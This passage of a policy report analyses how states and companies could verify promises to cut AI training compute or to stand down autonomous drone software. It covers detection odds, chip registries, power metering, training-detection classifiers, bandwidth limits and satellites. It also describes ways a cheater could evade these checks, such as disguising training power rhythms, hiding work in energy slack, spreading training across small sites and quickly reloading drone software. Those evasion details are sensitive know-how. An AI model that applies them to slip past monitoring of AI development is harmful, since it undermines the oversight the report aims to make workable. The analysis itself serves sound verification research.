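| Two years | Over 99% | 1.0 |

The last column shows that short pledges need faster checks. To catch a six-week breach nine times out of ten, inspectors would need about a 32 per cent chance of detecting it each week. A 20 per cent chance each month amounts to about 5 per cent a week. The column does not mean that two-year pledges need smaller penalties in dollars, because a longer breach would usually bring a larger gain.

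These figures also assume that the monthly chances of detection are independent. They often won't be, because whatever hid a site from inspectors in January will probably still hide it in February. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the site is somewhere the inspectors cannot see, the chance of missing the breach is still at least 30 per cent after two years.

Detection can also come too late. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an analysis published by War on the Rocks, notes that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Because the cheater keeps the weights, the credibility of a promise about training depends on the chance of discovering a violation before the run ends, unless the penalty is heavy enough to deter someone who expects to keep the model.

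False alarms make compliance less attractive, as Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, acknowledge. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest party in 2 per cent of months, it has a 38 per cent chance of at least one accusation in two years. If an accusation brings punishment either way, only the difference between the two chances deters:

(chance of detection − chance of a false accusation) × loss > gain from cheating

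Coe and Vaynman's own model covers a state that might arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the first state keeps the deal if:

[s + d × (1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that its secret programme succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the other side detects the programme before it succeeds, V is the value of the deal, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of the programme. The chance of losing the deal includes s because a state with new weapons has strong reason to reveal them and bargain harder.

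With illustrative values of 10 for V, 50 for G and 1 for k, if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 20 per cent, the other side needs at least an 88 per cent chance of detecting it. Anything that makes a secret AI project quicker, such as a more efficient training method, could therefore make previously adequate monitoring inadequate.

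Coe and Vaynman also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already faces a hundred. By the same reasoning, a complete halt to frontier training would need closer monitoring than a 30 per cent cut if the first hidden run would give the cheater a larger lead under a halt than under a cut.

What a violator would lose if caught is at least as uncertain as its chance of being caught. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, complains that the United States is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). If a rival believes this, even perfect detection may not deter it. The complaint has some support, since other states have been patient when countries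 were late in destroying their chemical weapons, although the United States did eventually leave the INF Treaty over an alleged violation. An automatic penalty, such as a forfeited deposit, would depend less on a government's willingness to act.

### What a fixed date does

Because the promise has a date, Northfield's customers, regulators and rivals can all tell whether it is drawing 140 megawatts on 30 June, as promised. Breaking a promise to cut "as soon as practicable" would be much harder to punish.

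Northfield also knows from the same date how long it can wait. If it does nothing until June, its rival will have learned nothing by May and may already have made its own reductions. If a cut is expensive, each side has a reason to wait until it sees the other move.

An end date can weaken the promise before that date arrives. Suppose a 12-month deal is worth 10 units a month to each side, and cheating brings a one-off gain of 15 but ends the deal at once. A side that cheated at the start would lose 120 units. At the start of the last month it would lose only 10, so it would gain by cheating. But if both sides expect the deal to collapse in the twelfth month, that month is worth nothing to them, and at the start of the eleventh each again has only 10 units to lose. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

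Real agreements seldom unravel so neatly, partly because neither side is certain how the other will reason or whether the deal will end on time. The parties can add to this uncertainty by making an extension likely, as Gorbachev did when he repeatedly extended the Soviet nuclear test moratorium. They could also have a third party hold the deposits for some months after the end date, so that a side that breaches the agreement in the final week can still lose its deposit.

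Developers could race once the commitment ends. If two developers stop frontier training for a year while their chip fleets grow 2.5-fold, both will restart with 2.5 times the chips and a year of new ideas, and each will strongly suspect the other of having started early. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce this danger. For example, the limit could rise by a tenth each month, with inspections continuing until it no longer constrained anyone.

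### Do interim milestones help?

Milestones help a rival detect delay early. If Northfield must cut 10 megawatts a month from January to June, its rival will know by the end of January if there is a problem. The rival can also make its own cuts each month, so that if Northfield betrays it after the first month, it will have made one month's cuts instead of six. Because the Chemical Weapons Convention set early milestones, other states knew years ahead that Russia would be late.

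Each step has to be large enough to measure. If the meters are accurate to within 5 per cent, they could be wrong by 10 megawatts at a site drawing 200, and the January cut might not be detectable. Three steps of 20 megawatts would be easier to verify than six of 10, though they would leave the rival more exposed at each step.

A developer can also meet the early milestones with its oldest chips and leave the newer ones, which it least wants to give up, until June. Measuring computing operations instead of megawatts would reduce this problem. However, milestones don't solve the problem of the end date, because there is always a last milestone. They are also useless if nobody responds when a party misses one.

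### Should one side act first?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two sides to start making concessions when neither trusts the other enough to sign anything. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains why, and invites the other side to reciprocate but does not demand it. It carries out the concession on the announced date in a way the other side can check. If the other side responds, the next concession is larger. If it does not, the first side tries a few more small concessions, but never gives up its ability to defend itself.

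A state could apply this to compute by idling 5 per cent of its training chips for 60 days and letting foreign inspectors watch. It would lose three days' worth of training. If its rival did the same, both could idle 10 per cent for the next 60 days. The case for acting first is that the state gives up little and may learn a lot about its rival. If it loses 1 unit by taking the step and would gain 4 from a matching response, the step is worth trying whenever the chance of a response is above one in four.

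The obvious objection is that the rival may accept the three days and carry on training. NIPP mocks the assumption that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Past rivals have responded both ways. Gorbachev reciprocated Bush's first steps in 1991 within about a week, but the United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet moratorium of the 1980s.

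Osgood's limits on the size of each step largely contain this loss, but they may also make the step less persuasive. If Quek's results hold between states, a gesture that sacrifices little persuades hardly anyone unless the sender can recover what it gives up. The first mover might therefore do better to pair its small cut with a deposit, which it gets back if it keeps the cut in place for the full 60 days.

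Timing may matter too. Jane Vaynman argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, and states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. It might therefore be worth repeating a failed gesture after a change of government.

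### Transparency and security

A state can remove most doubts about its conduct by letting its rival look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do this because inspectors, besides checking compliance, may also learn where the state's forces are weak and how to attack them. A deal therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the inspecting state but keep enough secret to protect the inspected one.

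In the first numerical example above, the inspecting state needed at least a 33 per cent chance of detection. If the other state can safely grant only enough access for a 25 per cent chance, no level of inspection satisfies both states, even if both want the deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some level of it would support a deal however great the temptation to cheat.

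Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

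Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies and newspapers could follow their construction without anyone's permission. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

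Negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict, as they did in the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access and relied partly on sensors that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman suggest two other remedies. One is better sensors that work from outside. The other is a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, though the Iraqi case shows how this can fail.

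### Civilian and military uses

AI chips serve hospitals, shops and armies, so inspectors would need a way to tell one use from another. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and industries use the technology, which determines how many other secrets the inspectors might see.

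| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states reached agreements with few difficulties over dual use | Warships and aircraft: states relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: states reached almost no agreements |

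Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the ban on biological weapons, has no adequate verification. A technology can move between cells. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, unlike the space rockets, so the United States could drop its demand for inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one.

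They place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They recommend limiting what states do with such technologies rather than which ones they possess, and concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

That verdict seems right for military software but too broad for compute. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of inspectors who must read an AI system's code to learn its purpose. Inspectors can check a promise to shut down a whole data centre without reading any code, because the building and its power supply are visible and every use of the chips stops. A promise to stop training while the same chips continue to serve customers is much closer to their dead zone. The full shutdown is easier to check but far more expensive, since it gives up both civilian income and military potential.

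### Could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley also puts compute between the extremes, closer to missiles than biotechnology is but mixed up with commercial and military work. He examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. This would reduce the danger of surprise without limiting either side, so it would be less demanding than a cut.

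Even this needs what negotiators call a bargaining range, a set of terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. Daley assumes that one exists and says he has not shown it. The assumption is plausible if both sides expect a small lead to be temporary. If the leader expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to warn anyone, even with better inspection technology.

He then sets out the risks of disclosure. A monitor that checks the size of a training run may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. A rival could use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if analysts combined them with satellite images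 and hiring records. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with more capable AI.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which makes the state more fearful. Better analysis helps the rival detect cheating but also lets it extract more secrets from the same data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it may reduce the access that a state can safely grant faster than it reduces the access that the rival needs. Daley has no measurements of either effect, so the argument is a reason to test monitoring systems for leaks but does not show that they will be self-defeating.

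He proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He says it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Some information would still leak, because no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

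Engineers cannot decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt the government could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspections.

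Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests could also point to a real way to cheat: setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. To keep similar disputes from stalling an AI agreement, Daley wants states, companies and independent scientists to start testing monitoring systems together before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades, and he thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles.

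## Can outsiders tell whether AI computing has fallen?

Outsiders can already check that a large data centre has shut down by counting its chips and watching its power supply. A partial cut is harder to check because outsiders also have to find out what the remaining chips are doing and whether the missing work has moved elsewhere. Most of the tools for that are still prototypes.

Suppose one of Northfield's sites draws 100 megawatts, enough for about 71,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. The company promises to reduce this to 60 megawatts by switching off 28,500 chips, and to use the other 43,000 only for serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such promises into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that the work Northfield declares is permitted, and that the company does no undeclared work, either at this site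 or at one they don't know about.

### Counting the chips

Northfield would first enter its chips in a registry that lists each one's type, serial number, owner and location. A custody record would add every transfer since the chip left the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a similar global registry, with identity checks on buyers, as part of a system for halting large training runs. The registry would be easier to set up because so few companies are in the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that advanced AI chips need both TSMC's processors and fast memory that only three companies make. Inspectors could therefore start from factory records, which Northfield cannot alter.

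The inspectors would then compare the registry with the racks. At 72 chips to a rack, the site has about 1,000 racks, few enough to check every one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says countries could begin such inspections immediately if they gave each other access. The inspectors would also install cameras, because a count is accurate only for the day of the visit. It would help if Northfield disconnected whole racks and let the inspectors seal them in place.

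A chip can also help prove its location. Several servers send it signals and time the replies. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method requires no visit and reveals only a rough position. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make another device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before states can rely on this method.

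Records and inspections together could give a reliable count of the chips at the site. They would not show how heavily Northfield was using the 43,000 remaining chips, or whether it owned others it had never declared.

### Metering the power

A meter clamped to the incoming cables can confirm that the load has fallen to 60 megawatts. Inspectors who own the meter don't have to trust Northfield's software, but they would also need to meter any generators or batteries on the site. Nearly all the electricity leaves the building as heat, so infrared images of the cooling equipment offer a rougher check from outside.

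Using less electricity does not always mean doing less computing. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so each operation costs less energy. In the ideal case, where voltage falls in step with speed, power varies with the cube of speed:

speed remaining = (power remaining)^(1/3) = 0.6^(1/3) ≈ 0.84

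Northfield could then leave all 71,000 chips on, meet its 60-megawatt limit and lose only 16 per cent of its computing. Real chips would lose more, because their voltage cannot fall that far and they use some power even when idle. Still, a promise to cut power also needs a count of disconnected chips.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss on a single chip. A meter can miss work because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, they measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even when inspectors know the number format of the declared work, an operation can use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A cheater can do the declared work with less energy and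 use the savings for undeclared work.

In units of the chip's full capacity, the energy reading leaves room for this much hidden work:

hidden work = declared share × (highest cost − lowest cost) / cheapest hidden cost + allowance for idle power

If the declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity, the result is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16. More declared work would provide more cover for hidden work but leave less free time on the chip. The worst case for the inspectors is 42 per cent. The result can exceed one because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

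That is an upper limit, calculated as if every uncertainty favoured the cheater at once. When Kimpson and his co-authors ran honest and dishonest jobs that used the same amount of energy, the dishonest ones hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The upper limit would fall to about 0.34 if inspectors reran the declared work on their own chips and knew the clock speed Northfield had used. It would fall to 0.059 if they could also assume that any hidden work uses at least as much energy as the AI workloads in the experiment, and that the chip is never cold.

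However, inspectors have no deployable way to confirm the clock speed, and without that confirmation the limit stays at about one. The calculation also covers only single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended it to a whole site. At Northfield, this uncertainty applies only to the 43,000 chips still running, because the sealed racks do no computing regardless of the meter reading.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a demonstration in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software cut the power draw of a 256-chip AI cluster by 25 per cent for three hours while the local grid was under strain. The software slowed or paused jobs whose users could accept a delay and protected the urgent ones. The test supports the idea that a company can cut power at short notice. But the partners wanted to help the grid, so nobody had a reason to hide computing,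 and the cluster had less than 1 per cent as many chips as Northfield's site. The chips also stayed in place and the cluster returned to normal afterwards, so its restoration time was very short.

### Telling training from inference

In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

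Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of tests. It needed only two power readings a second. Of the eight disguises they tested, only extreme disruption of the rhythm worked. This hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but with a full day of readings the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs.

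In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent, so a cheater would need roughly two to four times as many chip-hours. These results are promising, but nobody has repeated them with measurements from a real site. Other equipment with a similar cycle would set off the detector, and it might miss training that does not keep its chips synchronised.

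Two experiments used real hardware, though only one chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The most effective of four disguises reduced its detection of training to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model. An extra test for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised detection to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

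*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that records a chip's supply current during permitted work and then flags anything that looks different, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It failed without warning when the reference recording itself contained some training, so inspectors would have to control what the chip did while they made that recording.

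One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but across 43,000 chips it would mean about 4,900 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many connected chips raise alarms at the same time, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. This might work well, but nobody has shown that it does. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters.

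### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that serve users mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

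A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would easily carry the text from a group that produces 100,000 tokens a second, which comes to 0.4 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. The same link would take more than two days to carry one exchange of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, which comes to 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A large training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

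The limit would become weaker if developers learned to train with less communication. A method that exchanged a thousandth as much data would need only about three minutes per exchange. The limit also does not stop each group from training a small model or adjusting an existing one. Inspectors would therefore have to set it well below what inference needs today and review it as training methods changed. A very tight limit could slow ordinary services.

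### Re-running samples of the work

A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. Northfield would keep a log of everything its chips did, and inspectors would pick entries at random, rerun them on other chips and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time.

Northfield must not be able to rewrite the log after learning which entries the inspectors have chosen to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between the data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each server. This would create a fixed record of what went in and out, which inspectors could later compare with the declared work. The record alone would not prove that the work was permitted.

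The inspectors would then add up the chip-hours. Over 30 days, 43,000 chips provide about 31 million. If the inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 1.5 million remain unexplained each month. The illustrative run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier took 72 million chip-hours, so hiding it in that remainder would take nearly four years. If they can account for only 70 per cent, hiding the same run would take less than eight months. The inspectors therefore don't need to explain every chip-hour, as long as the unexplained part is too small to be useful.

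Re-running a job requires trust because whoever does it needs the code, weights and input, which may include customers' private data. Northfield would not hand these to a competitor, and China would not send them to an American laboratory. The usual proposal is a small data centre that both sides help to build and guard, where the samples can run without either side seeing them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult.

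Security features on the chips could make much of this automatic. A chip could block unapproved software and keep a protected record of its activity. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Many chips already have simpler versions for ordinary cybersecurity, but these may not withstand months of attacks by a state that physically has the chip. States would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Alternatively, engineers could attach a secure monitoring processor to each existing chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

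### Has the work moved elsewhere?

Even if the site passes every check, Northfield may have moved its 40 megawatts of training to rented chips. Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, because they bill for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing these records and adding up each customer's compute in FLOP. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information about that customer. The audits would also reveal much about a customer's business. They would not cover chips that Northfield secretly owned or borrowed from a friendly company that did not keep honest records.

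Large secret sites are much easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above this size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment of a 1-megawatt data centre looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

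A single new 40-megawatt site would therefore probably be noticeable, unless its owner had tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out actively hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site Northfield would need falls within that range.

There are also enough untraced chips to fill such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count, which matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a million chips would draw 1,400 megawatts, or 35 times the cut Northfield promised. Most may be doing ordinary work for small companies, but a registry that began with new chips would not help find them.

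People may be better than satellites at revealing a secret cluster, because building and running one takes skilled staff who could report it. Suppose 50 people know about the cluster and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 64 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only ten people know. The real chances would depend on how well the law protected whistleblowers and how much the staff believed in the project. In a state with strong secret police, the chance of a report could be close to zero.

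### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China ordered a large computing industry, Bitcoin mining, to stop. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to compete at solving puzzles, and anyone can estimate the worldwide amount of mining from how quickly the miners solve them. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that the worldwide total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. It estimated China's share at 44 per cent in May and zero in July and August.

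Some of the mining moved abroad, and the United States' share roughly doubled between April and August, to 35 per cent. China reappeared in the data in September with 22 per cent, and still had 21 per cent in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers doubted that so much mining had restarted within a month, so the earlier reported figure of zero was probably false. They thought many Chinese miners had probably continued in secret, disguising their locations by sending their traffic through foreign servers, and had become less cautious over time.

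The worldwide total was reliable because miners could not fake it, but the national shares were based on internet addresses, which miners could disguise. AI has no public measure like the worldwide total, so a similar fall in AI computing would be harder to see. However, a miner can work with a few machines in a shed, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data. Large training runs should therefore be harder to hide than mining, as long as they continue to need big sites.

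### Decentralised training and better algorithms

In decentralised training, chips at several sites work on one model over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run. Harack and colleagues assume that decentralised training will soon lose little efficiency, so that their proposals will still work if this happens. If an agreement covered only large sites, developers would also have more reason to make the method work. If Northfield spread its 40 megawatts of training over eight sites, each would need only 5 megawatts, below the size at which satellite monitoring is reliable.

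More efficient algorithms have a similar effect. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every year, work that takes 40 megawatts today would take 10 in two years and 5 in three. Unexplained chip-hours would also become more dangerous. In the earlier example, inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the site's chip-hours, and it would take nearly four years for the other 5 per cent to add up to a large run. If that run needed a tenth of the compute, it would take less than five months.

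Inspectors could respond by monitoring ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. The strictest would monitor any group of chips with the computing power of 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Satellites are useless at that scale, so Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory onwards, since a tracked chip stays in the registry wherever its owner puts it.

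This seems the better plan for new chips, but it cannot recover chips that disappeared before tracking began. As factories produce more chips, the hidden ones become a smaller share of the world's compute. But better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

### How much preparation would this take?

The next table gives the state of the main methods in 2026 and the information each might expose. The entries on exposure are partly judgements, because exposure depends on how inspectors handle the information.

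| Method | State in 2026 | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and custody records | Partial company and trade records | Who owns how much computing capacity |
| Inspections and cameras | Usable now | Hardware, layout and staff routines |
| Site power meters | Usable now for power, simulated for detecting training | The timing of experiments |
| Probes on single chips | Prototypes | Model designs and users' text, if misused |
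| Limits on links | Mostly existing parts | Network layout |
| Re-running work | Pilot on one rack | Code, weights and customer data |
| Security features on chips | Basic versions in use, stronger ones in research | Almost anything the chip does |
| Cloud audits | Providers already hold the records | Customers and their usage |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Usable now | Whatever the staff know |

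*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 methods by feasibility and reaches a similar conclusion. Most of the methods that are ready to use monitor activity or support administrative controls such as export licences. The methods an international treaty would need most, including chips that reliably meter their own use, are still in research and development.

Three long reports examine whether these checks could work between states, and they seem to disagree. Scher and Thiergart say states could probably verify many agreements, even if the agreements were needed very soon. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues believe states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, any one of which could be enough if fully developed. The layers are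 security features on chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, external sensors, whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

Most of the difference comes from how much access each report expects states to grant. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors can enter data centres and make up for immature technology. They agree that most of their other methods need years of work. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres and insist on secrecy. Their scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. A government could start with the first approach if it were willing to admit inspectors to a purely commercial site, but it would have to wait for the second if it wanted to keep its secrets.

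Baker and colleagues' view on timing falls between these two. They think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until research advances. Their scope is also narrower. They consider work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so smaller or more efficient projects could fall outside it.

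None of the three fully solves the problem of undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Harack and colleagues expect methods a country can use alone, such as satellites and spying, to reveal broad investments in chips and power, but not what the chips compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of an agreement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Their argument is convincing for small sites, but it relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more than that research suggests.

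If serious work had begun when Harack and colleagues published their report in 2025, their five years would end in 2030. There has been progress since then, but on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of H200 chips and re-runs its work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The post gives no results from either project, and both companies have a commercial interest in the field.

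Inspectors would hardly need to watch what Northfield's remaining 43,000 chips did if those chips could not train a large model at all. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart did their work, describes this possibility. It notes that the market for chips specialised for inference has been growing since 2024. But today's inference chips can still train models, though inefficiently, and a determined state might use them for that. Manufacturers would have to design new chips specifically to prevent training.

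The 60 megawatts that Northfield keeps would power about 600 racks, and the Amodo pilot covers only one. For a cut promised for next June, inspectors could confirm that 28,500 chips were disconnected and stayed disconnected. They would have to assume that Northfield could still use the other 43,000 for training, and set the size of the cut accordingly.

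## Can a state show that a military AI system has been stood down?

A state can show that it has put armed drones into storage, but it has no good way yet to show that it has removed a piece of software from drones that are still flying. Outsiders can watch a large data centre's cables and cooling equipment, but a drone carries its own computer and can run a different program on every flight.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An inspector can see a vehicle's cameras but may not know which algorithm interprets the images. Running a trained model also generally takes much less computing power than training it, so there may be no large cluster to look for.

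The software is also easy to copy and keep, like any model's weights. A hypothetical 2-gigabyte targeting program would fit on a memory card and load in under three minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second link.

Letting inspectors read the program would help show that a system has been stood down, but someone who learns how a drone recognises a tank may also learn how to hide a tank from it. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security especially difficult for weapons in service.

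### A drone fleet with a deadline

Suppose a state has 2,000 armed drones that can choose and attack targets without an operator. It promises that from 30 June 2027 none of them will be able to do this, although operators may still fly them by remote control. It could offer its rival four kinds of evidence.

The easiest measure is a declaration, in which the state lists its drones by serial number and base and announces that it has switched the function off. The list is a useful baseline, as the missile lists were under the INF Treaty, but it is not evidence about the software. If the function is a menu setting, a crew can switch it back on in seconds.

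Next, the state could let inspectors check the software. They would calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole program, and compare it with the hash of an approved version. If anyone has changed a single character, the hashes will differ. The inspectors would have to read the drone's memory with their own equipment, because the drone could be programmed to return the approved hash whatever software it was running.

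A matching hash proves only that the drone holds the approved program. Someone still has to establish what that program can do, and it may differ little from one that can attack without a human operator. Software that keeps a camera pointed at a moving truck for an operator already has much of what it would need to attack the truck without one.

The larger problem is that the fleet could be restored soon after the visit. If technicians can load 200 drones at a time, they need ten rounds of under three minutes each, or about half an hour in total once they have connected the cables. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem, and they discuss two possible remedies.

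One option is a device on each weapon that alerts inspectors to any change in its software. This could backfire on the eve of a conflict, when a routine improvement might look like a breach. The other option is to put the approved program in read-only memory, or build the permitted functions into the chip itself. An army could then no longer use updates to correct faults or respond to new enemy tactics, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had swapped the chip.

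The state could also remove the processor that runs the targeting program, leaving an empty socket for inspectors to photograph. If a technician needs 20 minutes to refit each one, 50 technicians could restore the fleet in about 13 hours. Holding the removed processors under seal in another country would slow this down, unless the state had secretly bought spares.

Even without the processor, a drone could send its video to a computer on the ground to pick the targets. Removing the camera would prevent this, but then a remote operator would have no video either.

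Finally, the state could put the drones in sealed containers at a depot, monitored by cameras inside and satellites overhead. If the depot is 1,000 kilometres from the units and trucks average 50 kilometres an hour, the drive alone takes 20 hours. Loading, unpacking and testing might extend the return to two or three days.

| Step | What others could see | Time to reverse | What the state gives up |
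|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Only the list | Seconds to minutes | Almost nothing |
| Software check | The installed program, on the day of the visit | About half an hour | Some secrecy |
| Removing processors | Empty sockets in the drones inspected | About 13 hours | Anything else the processor did |
| Storing the drones | Sealed containers, and movement at the depot | Two or three days | All use of the drones |

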